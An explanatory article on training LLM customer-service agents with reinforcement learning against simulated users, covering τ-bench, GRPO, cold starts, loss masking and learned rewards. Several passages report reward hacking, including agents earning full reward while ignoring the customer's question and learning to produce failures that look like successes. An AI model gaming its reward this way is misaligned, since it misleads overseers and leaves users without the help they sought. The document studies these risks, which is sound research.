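# Training LLM agents with reinforcement learning against simulated users: from task-success rewards to learned reward models

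## How an agent is trained against a simulated user

Customer-service agents built on large language models have to talk to a person and operate software on that person's behalf. Reinforcement learning can train them to do both. The model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Training also requires someone for the model to talk to, and researchers now often use a second language model to play that person. The model being trained is called the agent, or policy, and the model playing the person is called the simulated user.

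### One conversation

Suppose a customer has bought hiking boots and wants to exchange them for a larger pair. Before the conversation begins, the simulated user receives hidden instructions containing a name, a postcode and a goal. The user wants size 43 in brown, or in black if brown has sold out, and must not accept a refund. The agent never sees these instructions. It has a rulebook from the shop, which requires it to confirm who the customer is, and to describe any change and get a clear yes before making it. It also has a few tools, which are functions that look up an order, search the stock or alter the shop's database. Benchmarks also call the rulebook a "policy", but the word has a different meaning in reinforcement learning.

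The simulated user starts by complaining that their boots pinch. The agent asks for a name and postcode, and the user provides them. The agent then calls the lookup tool, and the database returns the order. A turn is one agent message or tool call together with the reply it receives. Over the next few turns, the agent finds that brown is unavailable, offers black, gets the user's agreement and calls the exchange tool. The simulated user has no more requests and ends the conversation. The complete record, including tool calls, is called a rollout or trajectory.

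Some conversations would never end by themselves, so there is also a cap. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, a training system from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, set it at 30 turns. (Their formal definition of a turn runs from one user message to the agent's next message and takes in every tool call between them, so turn counts from different papers do not always compare.)

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the state that a correct exchange would have produced. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, a single number for the whole rollout. An agent that was courteous throughout but ordered the wrong size, 42, gets 0.

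### Why recordings and real people do not suffice

Shops have plenty of transcripts from which an agent can learn to imitate clerks. But a transcript contains only the customer's replies to what the clerk said. If the agent asks about colour where the clerk asked for a postcode, the transcript won't contain the customer's answer. Zhao and colleagues note that users adjust their questions and expectations to the model's responses, which a fixed script cannot do.

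Some evidence from mathematics suggests that stale data hurts performance even without a user. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, sampled either once from the initial model or continually from the current one. The two did about equally well early on. Later the fresh samples gave much better results, because by then the model differed considerably from the one that had produced the old data. The harm is probably greater with recorded conversations, because the customer's half goes stale as well, whereas a maths problem stays the same as the model changes.

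Real people would solve this, but it would take too much of their time. Zhao and colleagues trained on 165 tasks for 25 passes, with eight rollouts per task on each pass, or about 33,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that is 2,750 hours of typing for one training run. The eight conversations in a group should also start from the same customer with the same goal and no memory of the previous attempts, which is easy to arrange with a language model but hard with a person. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason for simulation in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that simulate an agent's surroundings in text. They write that real users are too unpredictable or too sparse for reinforcement learning.

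Simulated users also cost money, and their price determines how many rollouts fit the budget. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which compares seven simulators, therefore recommends the cheapest one that is faithful enough. Fidelity matters even when it does not affect the reward. When simulated users disclosed too much, the agent in that study earned the same reward but asked fewer questions.

### The shops, airlines and phones of τ-bench

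The boots example could have come from τ-bench, a benchmark that the company Sierra launched in June 2024 to test customer-service agents in two domains, retail and airline. Researchers soon used it for training as well. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes each task as having a customer profile, an instruction for the simulated user, a list of correct tool calls and a target database state. The benchmark compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from a database's contents, of the final and target databases, and any difference counts as failure.

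τ-bench is attractive for training because it combines the simulated user, the agent with its tools and the automatic reward in one package. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses it partly for that reason, and also because its tasks are realistically complex and human users can replace the simulator without changes to the agent or the reward.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept both domains and added a third, telecom, in which the customer also acts. For example, a customer without mobile data may have to switch off airplane mode, which the agent has no tool to do. The simulated user therefore has 30 tools for controlling a mock phone, while the agent has 13 tools. Formally, this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The agent and the user share one world, but each sees only part of it, and only one acts at a time.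 The agent has to diagnose the problem and talk the user through the repair. Models did markedly better when Barres and colleagues removed the user and gave the agent all the tools. Having to guide a user lowered their success rate by around 20%.

A program assembles the telecom tasks from small parts. Each part has a function that breaks something (such as turning airplane mode on), the tool calls that repair it, and an assertion that must hold at the end (such as the phone having service). Combining the parts gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114, alongside 115 in retail and 50 in airline. A telecom task counts as solved when its assertions hold, regardless of how the conversation went. The mock phone also constrains the simulated user, because the user's answers about the status bar come from a database instead of being invented by the model.

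The current version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adds live voice calls and banking tasks that require searching 698 internal documents. It also repairs faults in the older tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, counts 24 of the 50 original airline tasks with known problems such as wrong answer keys or contradictory rules. A wrong key shifts every benchmark score a little, but it does more harm in training, where the agent can receive a 0 for doing the right thing and learn from that score.

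### GRPO, step by step

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the task may have been easy enough for any agent to complete. The learning algorithm needs a baseline to compare the reward with. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text and uses that prediction as the baseline. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when only the last token (word fragment) of a long text carries a score. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the second network. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the average reward is the baseline.

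Applied to conversations, one round goes like this:

1. Take a task and let the agent hold $G$ separate conversations about it, with enough randomness in its word choice that they differ. Zhao and colleagues used $G = 8$.
2. Score each rollout, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the rollout did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

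4. Assign $A_i$ to every token that the agent wrote in rollout $i$. Adjust the agent's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.
5. Start again with the updated agent and fresh conversations.

Say the agent attempts the boot exchange four times. The first and fourth attempts succeed, the second orders the wrong size and the third issues a refund. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (This uses the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out, which divides the squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by one less, as some statistical software does, gives ±0.87 and changes nothing of substance.)

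A success counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the four attempts had worked, it would have received about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When a fraction $p$ of a group succeeds, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. One lucky conversation on a hard task therefore affects the model's weights much more than another success on an easy task.

In step 4 the algorithm maximises

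$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated agent gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it had when the agent produced the rollout. The clipping removes any gain from moving that ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction, which limits how far a single batch can change the agent. The last term penalises distance from a reference model, usually the agent as it was before reinforcement learning. Its weight $\beta$ is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the runs of Zhao and colleagues.

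Step 4 gives every token in an attempt the same score. In the attempt that ended with the wrong size, the agent may have checked the customer's identity perfectly, but those tokens still get −1. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents* illustrates this with a failed rollout of five turns, in which every turn is penalized equally. Working out which turns caused the failure is the problem of credit assignment. Plain GRPO relies on averaging over many groups, since good habits should turn up more often in the successful rollouts.

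### Groups that teach nothing, and the cold start

If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are also 0. The advantage is then zero divided by zero, which training software treats as zero. The group therefore adds nothing to the update except the pull towards the reference model. The same happens when all four attempts succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups and stresses that the task itself may still be worthwhile, even though this sample contained no contrast. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both successes and failures. This is practical for maths answers, but in conversations each replacement group requires several more complete dialogues with a simulated user, which may be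 a commercial model billed by the token.

Before any training, Qwen3-8B, the smallest model that Zhao and colleagues used, passed 11% of the τ-bench airline tasks. If every task had that same 11% chance of success, about 39% of groups of eight would be silent, with no successes. The real share is higher because the chance varies between tasks, some of which are fairly easy and others nearly impossible.

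An SFT (supervised fine-tuning) cold start is meant to address this. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example conversations token by token. A short round teaches the agent how to call a tool, how to recover from an error message, and when to ask the customer something. The agent only needs to succeed occasionally after this round, so that some groups contain both successes and failures and GRPO has differences in reward to learn from.

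Zhao and colleagues built about 2,000 such conversations across nine scenarios. In five scenarios, language models played the agent, the user and the tools, generating each tool's output from a small synthetic database. In the other four, real software servers ran the tools. Human experts and a second model then removed the invalid conversations. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) reused 1,580 conversations from the public release for its cold start, and *CM2* (2026), which also trains tool-using agents, used a set of 8,000.

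A cold start is not always necessary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, R1-Zero, that was trained without one because its developers suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. The model already scored 15.6% on a hard mathematics competition at the start of training, so it had successes to build on. However, its output mixed languages and was hard to read, which would matter for an agent whose output goes to customers. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a cold start of several thousand examples.

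### What the loss leaves out

A rollout is one long text made up of what the agent and the simulated user wrote and what the database returned. Only the agent's tokens should count in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so Zhao and colleagues mask the others by leaving them out of the sum over $t$ in the formula above.

Without the mask, training on a successful exchange would raise the probability of everything in the transcript, including "my boots pinch" and the stock list. The agent would learn to produce the customer's lines and, worse, to write out database results that it should look up. The ratio $\rho$ would also be meaningless for the customer's tokens, because it assumes that the agent sampled them, when in these runs they came from GPT-4o, which played the customer. The agent still reads the masked text in its context and responds to it, but isn't rewarded or penalized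 for it.

The cold start also requires masking user messages and tool results, as *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* does. The simulated user in that work is frozen, meaning its weights don't change while the agent learns.

### Where the reward comes from

The reward so far has come from a programmatic check, which accepts any conversation that reaches the right end state. Zhao and colleagues also liked that an agent cannot earn the reward just by formatting its tool calls correctly. However, the reward depends only on what the program inspects. The original τ-bench also required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools, so an agent in their training could fix the order, ignore the customer's question and still earn the full reward.

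A database does not record much of what people want from a conversation. One remedy is to base the reward on the simulated user's reaction. The model that plays the customer is given the hidden goal, so it can report whether the agent met it or how well the last message was received. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses such immediate reactions during training. This reward can be given at every turn and needs no separate grader. But because the same model plays the customer and scores the agent, the agent may learn behavior that this particular model scores highly.

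An LLM judge separates the two roles. The judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the transcript and scores it according to a prompt. Barres and colleagues allow for judging by plain-language criteria, such as whether the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. *CM2* splits the verdict into a checklist, so the judge answers narrower questions than whether the conversation was good.

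The last option is to train a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model labelled the pairs, comparing the answers in each pair four times in random order to cancel out any preference for whichever came first. A trained reward model can therefore inherit the biases of an LLM judge. Long optimisation against it can also lead to reward hacking, where the agent finds answers that score well without being good. For that reason, DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models in its reasoning training. In the final stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

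### From cooperative customers to lasting personas

The customer with the boots knew what he wanted and answered when asked. Li and colleagues' survey arranges research on simulated users by how far the users depart from this cooperative, task-oriented type. Next come vague users, who leave out what the agent needs to know, then emotional users, whose feelings the agent has to handle, and finally users with a persistent persona. In the survey's account, rewards change along with the users, from one signal for task success to dedicated reward models.

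The steps are ordered by complexity, not by date. The survey's main examples of cooperative, vague and emotional users all date from 2025, and its persona example is from 2026. The steps also overlap. UserRL, which the survey places at the cooperative end, includes environments for persuasion and for clarifying what a user means, and a vague customer's order can still be verified with a simple database check.

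## Scripted users and the first learned rewards, before 2025

Researchers were training dialogue systems against simulated users long before language models could simulate a customer. Most of these systems were telephone services for finding a restaurant, bar or hotel. Software converted what the caller said into a dialogue act, such as "inform: food = Italian". The agent replied with another act, which a template turned into a sentence. The agent therefore learned only which act to choose next, sometimes from as few as six.

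### Dialogue as a decision problem

In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) treated the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem. They described a system by its states, its actions and a strategy that picks an action in each state. Once every action has a numerical penalty and every change of state has a probability, this is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to record everything relevant. In a restaurant service, it might record that the caller wants Italian food and has not yet named an area. Asking about the area will probably lead to a state in which the agent knows it, though the speech recogniser may misrecognise the answer.

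A learning algorithm can find a good strategy by trial and error, but it needs many dialogues. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) estimate that a typical recorded corpus has on the order of a thousand dialogues, while training needs on the order of ten thousand. Recordings also cannot show how a user would respond if the agent acted differently, as Schatzmann and Young (2009) point out in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*.

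### A user made from a stack

Schatzmann and colleagues wrote a simulated user that needed no data. It has a goal, made up of constraints and requests, and an agenda, which is a stack of the dialogue acts it has yet to perform. In their example, the goal is to find a central bar that serves beer and get its name, address and phone number. The program turns each constraint into an "inform" act and each request into a "request" act, then stacks them on top of a "bye" act. The simulated user speaks by taking one or more acts off the top, and each item in the system's reply can push a new act onto the stack.

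Suppose the system mishears "beer", offers a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulated user adds "cheap" to its goal and pushes an act onto its stack to state that preference. It then pushes a correction on top, so it says "No, beer please!" first and leaves the price for the next turn. When the system asks whether beer is right, the user pops three acts at once, confirming beer and asking for somewhere cheap and in the centre. The system then names a bar and its street, which leaves only the request for the phone number and the goodbye on the stack.

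The number of acts taken off at once represents how much initiative the user shows. Schatzmann and colleagues set its distribution by hand, along with the other probabilities. They trained an agent from a random start for 60,000 simulated dialogues, and its performance levelled off after about 25,000. Then 40 people, some of them non-native speakers, held 160 dialogues with it. The recogniser's word error rate was almost 30%, which the agent handled by tracking probabilities over possible states instead of assuming one. It recommended a correct venue in 145 dialogues, or 90.6%. The test didn't compare the agent with one trained another way, but it does show that a crude scripted user can be enough for a simple task.

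### Twenty points, minus the turns

The reward in that experiment was 20 points for completing the task and −1 for every turn, values that Schatzmann and colleagues called arbitrary. Many later systems used some version of it:

$$R = 20 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{success}] - N$$

where $N$ is the number of turns. An agent that finds the right restaurant in six turns gets 14 points, and one that needs twelve turns gets 8. A call that fails after three turns scores −3, and one that fails after ten scores −10.

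An extra question subtracts one point and success adds 20, so a question raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Asking "did you say the south?" may be worthwhile on a noisy line but not on a clear one. The formula also gives an agent with no chance of success the highest reward for ending the call immediately, which is undesirable.

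Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, argue that the penalty can make agents end the dialogue before completing the task. One agent in their experiments averaged three turns and succeeded in only 28.9% of dialogues, which they attribute to this reward. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because two other agents with the same reward took about ten turns. Also, in this version, with 80 points for success and −40 for failure, an extra question raises the expected reward if it adds even one percentage point to the chance of success.

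### When nobody can check the success

*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) describes a plan to train the agent in simulation, then deploy it with real people and let it keep learning. The 20-point success reward becomes a problem in the second stage. A program can check whether the agent met a simulated user's goal because the simulator knows that goal, but real callers don't provide a list of their constraints and requests.

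Researchers could pay people to pursue an assigned goal, but the success score was still unreliable. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user who is told to get a restaurant's phone number and address, but asks only for the number and leaves satisfied. The program records a failure even though the user reports a success. User ratings are also hard to rely on, because paid users answer carelessly and ordinary callers often won't stay to answer. An earlier method kept only the dialogues on which the program and the user agreed, but it needed about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones and still required a known goal.

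Su and colleagues instead trained a reward model during the live calls. First, a neural network learned to compress a dialogue of any length into 64 numbers, using 8,565 earlier dialogues and no ratings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar past cases and also estimates its own uncertainty, then took those numbers and predicted whether the user would call the dialogue a success:

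$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's estimate of an underlying score, $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty in that estimate, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. If the dialogue is unlike any that users have rated, $\mu$ is near 0 and $\sigma^2$ is large, so $p$ is close to 0.5. After a warm-up period, the system asked the caller for a rating only when $p$ was between 0.15 and 0.85, and otherwise used the prediction. A noise term in the model allowed for careless ratings.

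They tested this on a live telephone service for Cambridge restaurants, with crowd workers as callers. Between the 400th and 500th training dialogues, users reported success in 91.7% of calls with the agent trained using the reward model, and in 90.7% with an agent that requested a rating after every call. This difference was not significant. Between the 500th and 850th dialogues, the rates were 90.9% and 87.1%, a significant difference, presumably because the noise term helped. The agent with the reward model requested about 150 ratings over the 850 dialogues.

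However, the model often mistook failed dialogues for successes, and almost never the reverse. Across three training runs, it relied on its own prediction for 2,096 dialogues. Users rated 204 of these as failures, but the model identified only 52% of those failures and rewarded the rest as successes. Su and colleagues attributed this to the scarcity of failures in the training data as the agent improved. Such errors are a problem in a reward because the agent could learn to produce failures that look like successes. The learned part also replaced only the success bonus, so the agent still lost one point per turn, whatever happened in that turn.

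### Learning a reward for every turn

Takanobu and colleagues replaced the whole hand-set formula. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks at how people behave and infers a reward that would explain it. Their data was MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 conversations between people about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar matters. A small network $f$ scores each pair of a dialogue state $s$ and an action $a$. Training raises its scores for what the human assistants did and lowers them for what the agent did. The agent's reward for a turn is

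$$\hat{r}(s,a) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent gives to that action. The second term favours actions the agent rarely chooses, which keeps it from settling on one habit too early. The agent and the scoring network take turns learning. As the agent becomes more like the human assistants, the network has to find subtler differences. This probably also makes the reward harder to exploit than a fixed one, because any trick the agent discovers soon becomes an example of what to mark down.

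The agent completed 86.5% of tasks with an agenda-based user. An agent with the same design and learning algorithm (PPO), but trained on the hand-set reward, completed 59.1%, even though that reward was calculated using the user's true goal. Both agents started with a short round of imitation, much like a modern cold start. When Takanobu and colleagues instead added up the learned rewards and gave the agent the total at the end, it completed 76.4%, so roughly ten points of the improvement came from delivering the reward turn by turn.

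The agent also beat the human assistants' 75.0%, but mostly because the people playing customers had forgotten to ask for some of the required information. A more serious limitation is that success fell to 19.7% with a second simulated user, a neural network that was trained on the same data and sometimes gave unreasonable replies. The hand-set reward did about as badly with this user, at 18.3%, so a better reward did not make up for a poor simulated user. Human judges preferred the new agent's dialogues, but they only read transcripts of it talking to the agenda-based user and never talked to it themselves.

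### Six simulators, six different agents

The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of training in simulation. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), Shi, Qian and colleagues measured how that gap affects the trained agent. They built six simulated users for one restaurant task and trained an agent against each, with the same algorithm and reward (+1 for success, −1 for failure and −0.1 per extra turn).

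Three of the six simulated users followed a hand-written agenda, and the other three had learned their behaviour from recorded dialogues. To word their messages, some filled in templates, some retrieved sentences that real users had written, and some generated sentences with a neural network. Each agent then talked to all six simulators and to 100 crowd workers. The workers said whether the agent had solved their problem, and "partially" counted as half.

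| Simulated user in training | Success with that user | Average over all six users | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned end to end | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

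The score with the training simulator predicted human ratings poorly. The agent that ranked fifth on that score ranked first with people, though its lead over the second was negligible. The average score over all six simulators had the same top two agents as the human ratings, so Shi and colleagues recommend testing on several simulators when there is no money for human tests.

The simulated user's wording alone had a large effect on success. The agent trained on templates succeeded 97.5% of the time in a fresh run with the user it had trained with, but only 54% of the time with a user that followed the same agenda and spoke in retrieved sentences. The simulators with learned behaviour stuck to the most common paths in the data. They seldom asked whether anything else was available, so their agents had little practice with a question that real users do ask.

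People's ratings of a simulator did not predict its value for training either. Volunteers who read sample dialogues rated the learned user with templates highest, at 4.74 out of 5, and gave the agenda user with retrieved sentences 3.74. But the agent trained with that agenda user served real people better.

### Language models on both sides

A user that works in dialogue acts can only do what its designer has listed. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, dropped the acts and had two neural language models chat in free text. The models had first learned from film subtitles. As there was no task to complete, the researchers wrote a reward for good conversation, with three parts:

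$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

The first part of the reward, $r_1$, is high when a message is unlikely to get one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". The second penalises a speaker for repeating the meaning of their previous message, and the third rewards messages that fit the conversation so far. Judges compared five-turn conversations from the model before and after this training, and preferred the later ones 72% of the time and the earlier ones 12%. For single replies the split was only 40% to 36%, so the improvement was in keeping a conversation going.

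The reward also compared only a speaker's consecutive messages, so it did not penalize longer loops. In some conversations, the two models kept asking each other's name and age. The researchers concluded that no hand-written reward could cover what makes a conversation good, and that ideally the reward would come from people.

By 2023, language models could generate plausible customers. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to invent personas and then write both sides of whole conversations. Each prompt specified the persona and whether the agent would succeed, which set the reward before the dialogue was written. A second pass revised the text because the imagined people tended to reveal everything about themselves without being asked. GPT-2, a much smaller model, then learned from this fixed collection through offline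 reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of each choice from existing data, without a live user.

Twelve people tried the trained agent as a tutor and as a travel agent. As a tutor, it scored 4.2 out of 5 for user satisfaction, against 2.4 for GPT-3.5 prompted to do the same job. As a travel agent, it scored 4.1 against 3.5. GPT-3.5 tended to open with a long questionnaire, while the trained agent asked one short question at a time. In a larger test with 50 simulated travellers, final success rates were almost equal, at 86% and 82%. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the simulated travellers, which had a favourite activity in their prompt and named their preferences readily, while an undecided real person would be vaguer. However, the trained agent's first suggestion was right 44% of the time, against 18% for GPT-3.5.

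They also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of the same conversations. For the tutor, satisfaction was 3.7 with reinforcement learning and 1.8 with imitation. But the researchers had looked for difficult user behaviour that was missing from the data, played those users themselves and shown participants the transcripts. The comparison therefore covers cases where they expected imitation to fail.

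*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) returned to live conversation. In one of its tasks, Twenty Questions, the agent has to guess a hidden word from a list of 157, and a small language model answers "yes", "no" or "invalid question". The agent loses one point every turn until it guesses the word, the same per-turn penalty used in earlier work but without the bonus.

ArCHer learns at two levels. A critic, which is a separate network, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after asking question $a$ at point $s$ in the game, and $V(s)$, the total to expect before the agent has chosen a question. It learns by making its estimates agree from one turn to the next:

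$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward for this turn, $s'$ is the next point in the game and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of that question, and it becomes the reward for the tokens in it. If the agent could expect to lose nine more points and a good question reduces this to seven, the question gets +2, even if the agent later loses the game. GRPO would give every question in the game the same advantage.

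The critic can also reuse old games, while PPO discards them after each update. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while PPO needed more than 100,000. That is a modest score, since an agent trained only by imitation scored −16.8 in a separate offline test, but ArCHer's final score was also well above those of the other methods. The GPT-2 agents began with supervised training on mediocre games so that they would explore usefully. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, could skip this step on an easier version of the game with ten words because it already won some of the time.

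Zhou and colleagues used guessing games because a program can score them. They avoided more realistic dialogue and tutoring tasks, which needed either costly user studies or metrics that did not directly measure whether the agent had completed its task.

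## Cooperative LLM users and rewards for task success

In 2025 researchers found a way to score conversations that were more useful than guessing games. They gave the simulated user a finished piece of work, such as a working function or a published article, as a goal hidden from the agent. The user could then answer the agent's questions, and a program could compare the agent's result with the original. Most simulated users between February and August 2025 cooperated in this way.

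### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Assistants usually learn from ratings of single replies, and a clarifying question tends to be rated badly because it hasn't solved anything yet. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes a function that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. Another reply asks about such choices first. An LLM judge of helpfulness prefers the reply with code, while an automatic test gives both replies zero because the code is wrong and the question contains no code.

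Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by simulating the conversation that follows it. Their multiturn-aware reward for a reply $m$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the user's hidden goal and $f$ is a possible continuation. In practice they average over three sampled continuations, each at most two turns long, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The score of a conversation has three parts:

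$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J$$

$S$ measures task success, for example whether the code passes its tests. $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $J$ is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent engages with the user. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the length penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens.

Suppose the agent asks a question, and two of the three continuations end in working code. Each of these takes 800 tokens and gets 0.8 from the judge, so it scores 1 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4. The third fails after 1,200 tokens and gets 0.5 from the judge, so it scores 0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. The reward for asking the question is the average of the three scores, 0.9, even though asking it did not complete the task.

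Unlike an outcome reward, this reward scores a single reply, because all three simulations start from that reply. ArCHer trained a critic to predict a similar quantity. Wu and colleagues estimate theirs by sampling, which needs no second network but requires simulating three extra stretches of conversation for every reply they score.

The simulated user was not perfectly cooperative. Its prompt told it to make vague or incomplete requests early on, to save effort, and to make occasional mistakes, such as a misspelling or a wrong date. But it was also given the finished article or the full problem and told to provide details when the assistant asked.

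Wu and colleagues began training with 500 recorded conversations for each of three kinds of task, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They used the reward to rank several possible replies at each turn. One version of Llama-3.1-8B then learned to reproduce the best reply, and another was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. They continued training both versions in live simulation, using PPO for the first and DPO for the second.

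| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes tests | Maths answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Supervised on the best replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Supervised, then live PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Recorded pairs, then live DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. In absolute terms, the online DPO version gained two percentage points on code, four on mathematics and 1.8 points on documents in BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a document shares with the original article. Its interactivity scores rose much more, by 46.3% on average. However, an LLM judge scored interactivity in both training and testing, so part of that gain may reflect what LLM judges tend to score highly.

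The look-ahead itself seems to help. On the document task, a reward with the same three parts but no simulated continuation gave worse results than any version that simulated one to three turns ahead. Two turns offered the best balance between performance and cost.

After training, Llama also asked for clarification more often on a task it wasn't trained on, answering questions about short stories. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also did so on 28% of the clear questions, up from about 10%.

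### Two hundred writers

Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowd workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant. Each worker got the original Llama, the prompted version or the trained one, without knowing which, and exchanged at least eight messages with it. Users of the trained assistant reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than users of the original and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than users of the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. About 57% of the trained assistant's users rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of the original's users.

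Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two rose. One participant liked the trained assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", and another complained of having to repeat information.

This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real people, but the study's instructions made the test easier. Workers wrote private notes beforehand and were instructed to share them gradually and to answer the assistant's questions. The simulated user had very similar instructions. People who paste in everything at once, or ignore questions, might benefit less from an assistant that tends to ask questions.

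### A critic that can see the solution

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month after *CollabLLM*, took a different approach to crediting individual turns. It introduced ColBench, a benchmark in which an agent works with a simulated human collaborator on programming or web design.

In the programming tasks, the agent receives a short, incomplete description of a function. The collaborator has the reference code and answers questions about what the function should do. The agent has at most ten turns. Hidden tests then check its code, and it succeeds only if every test passes. In the design tasks, the collaborator compares the agent's web page with a reference page and describes what should change. The final score measures how similar the two pages look.

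Credit assignment is difficult here too. Suppose the agent asks whether an empty list should produce zero or an error. It's hard to tell from the conversation alone whether the question was useful, but someone with the reference code could see at once whether empty lists get special treatment. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the reference solution to a critic but not to the agent. The critic is only needed during training, so the agent doesn't need a reference solution when it later works with users.

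The critic is itself a language model, and it expresses the advantage of a turn through its own token probabilities:

$$A(h_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's message at turn $t$, $L$ is its length in tokens, $h_t$ is the conversation before it and $c$ is the hidden solution. The critic is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. A message has a positive advantage if training has raised the probability that the critic assigns to it. Dividing by $L$ prevents long messages from getting extreme scores merely because they have more tokens.

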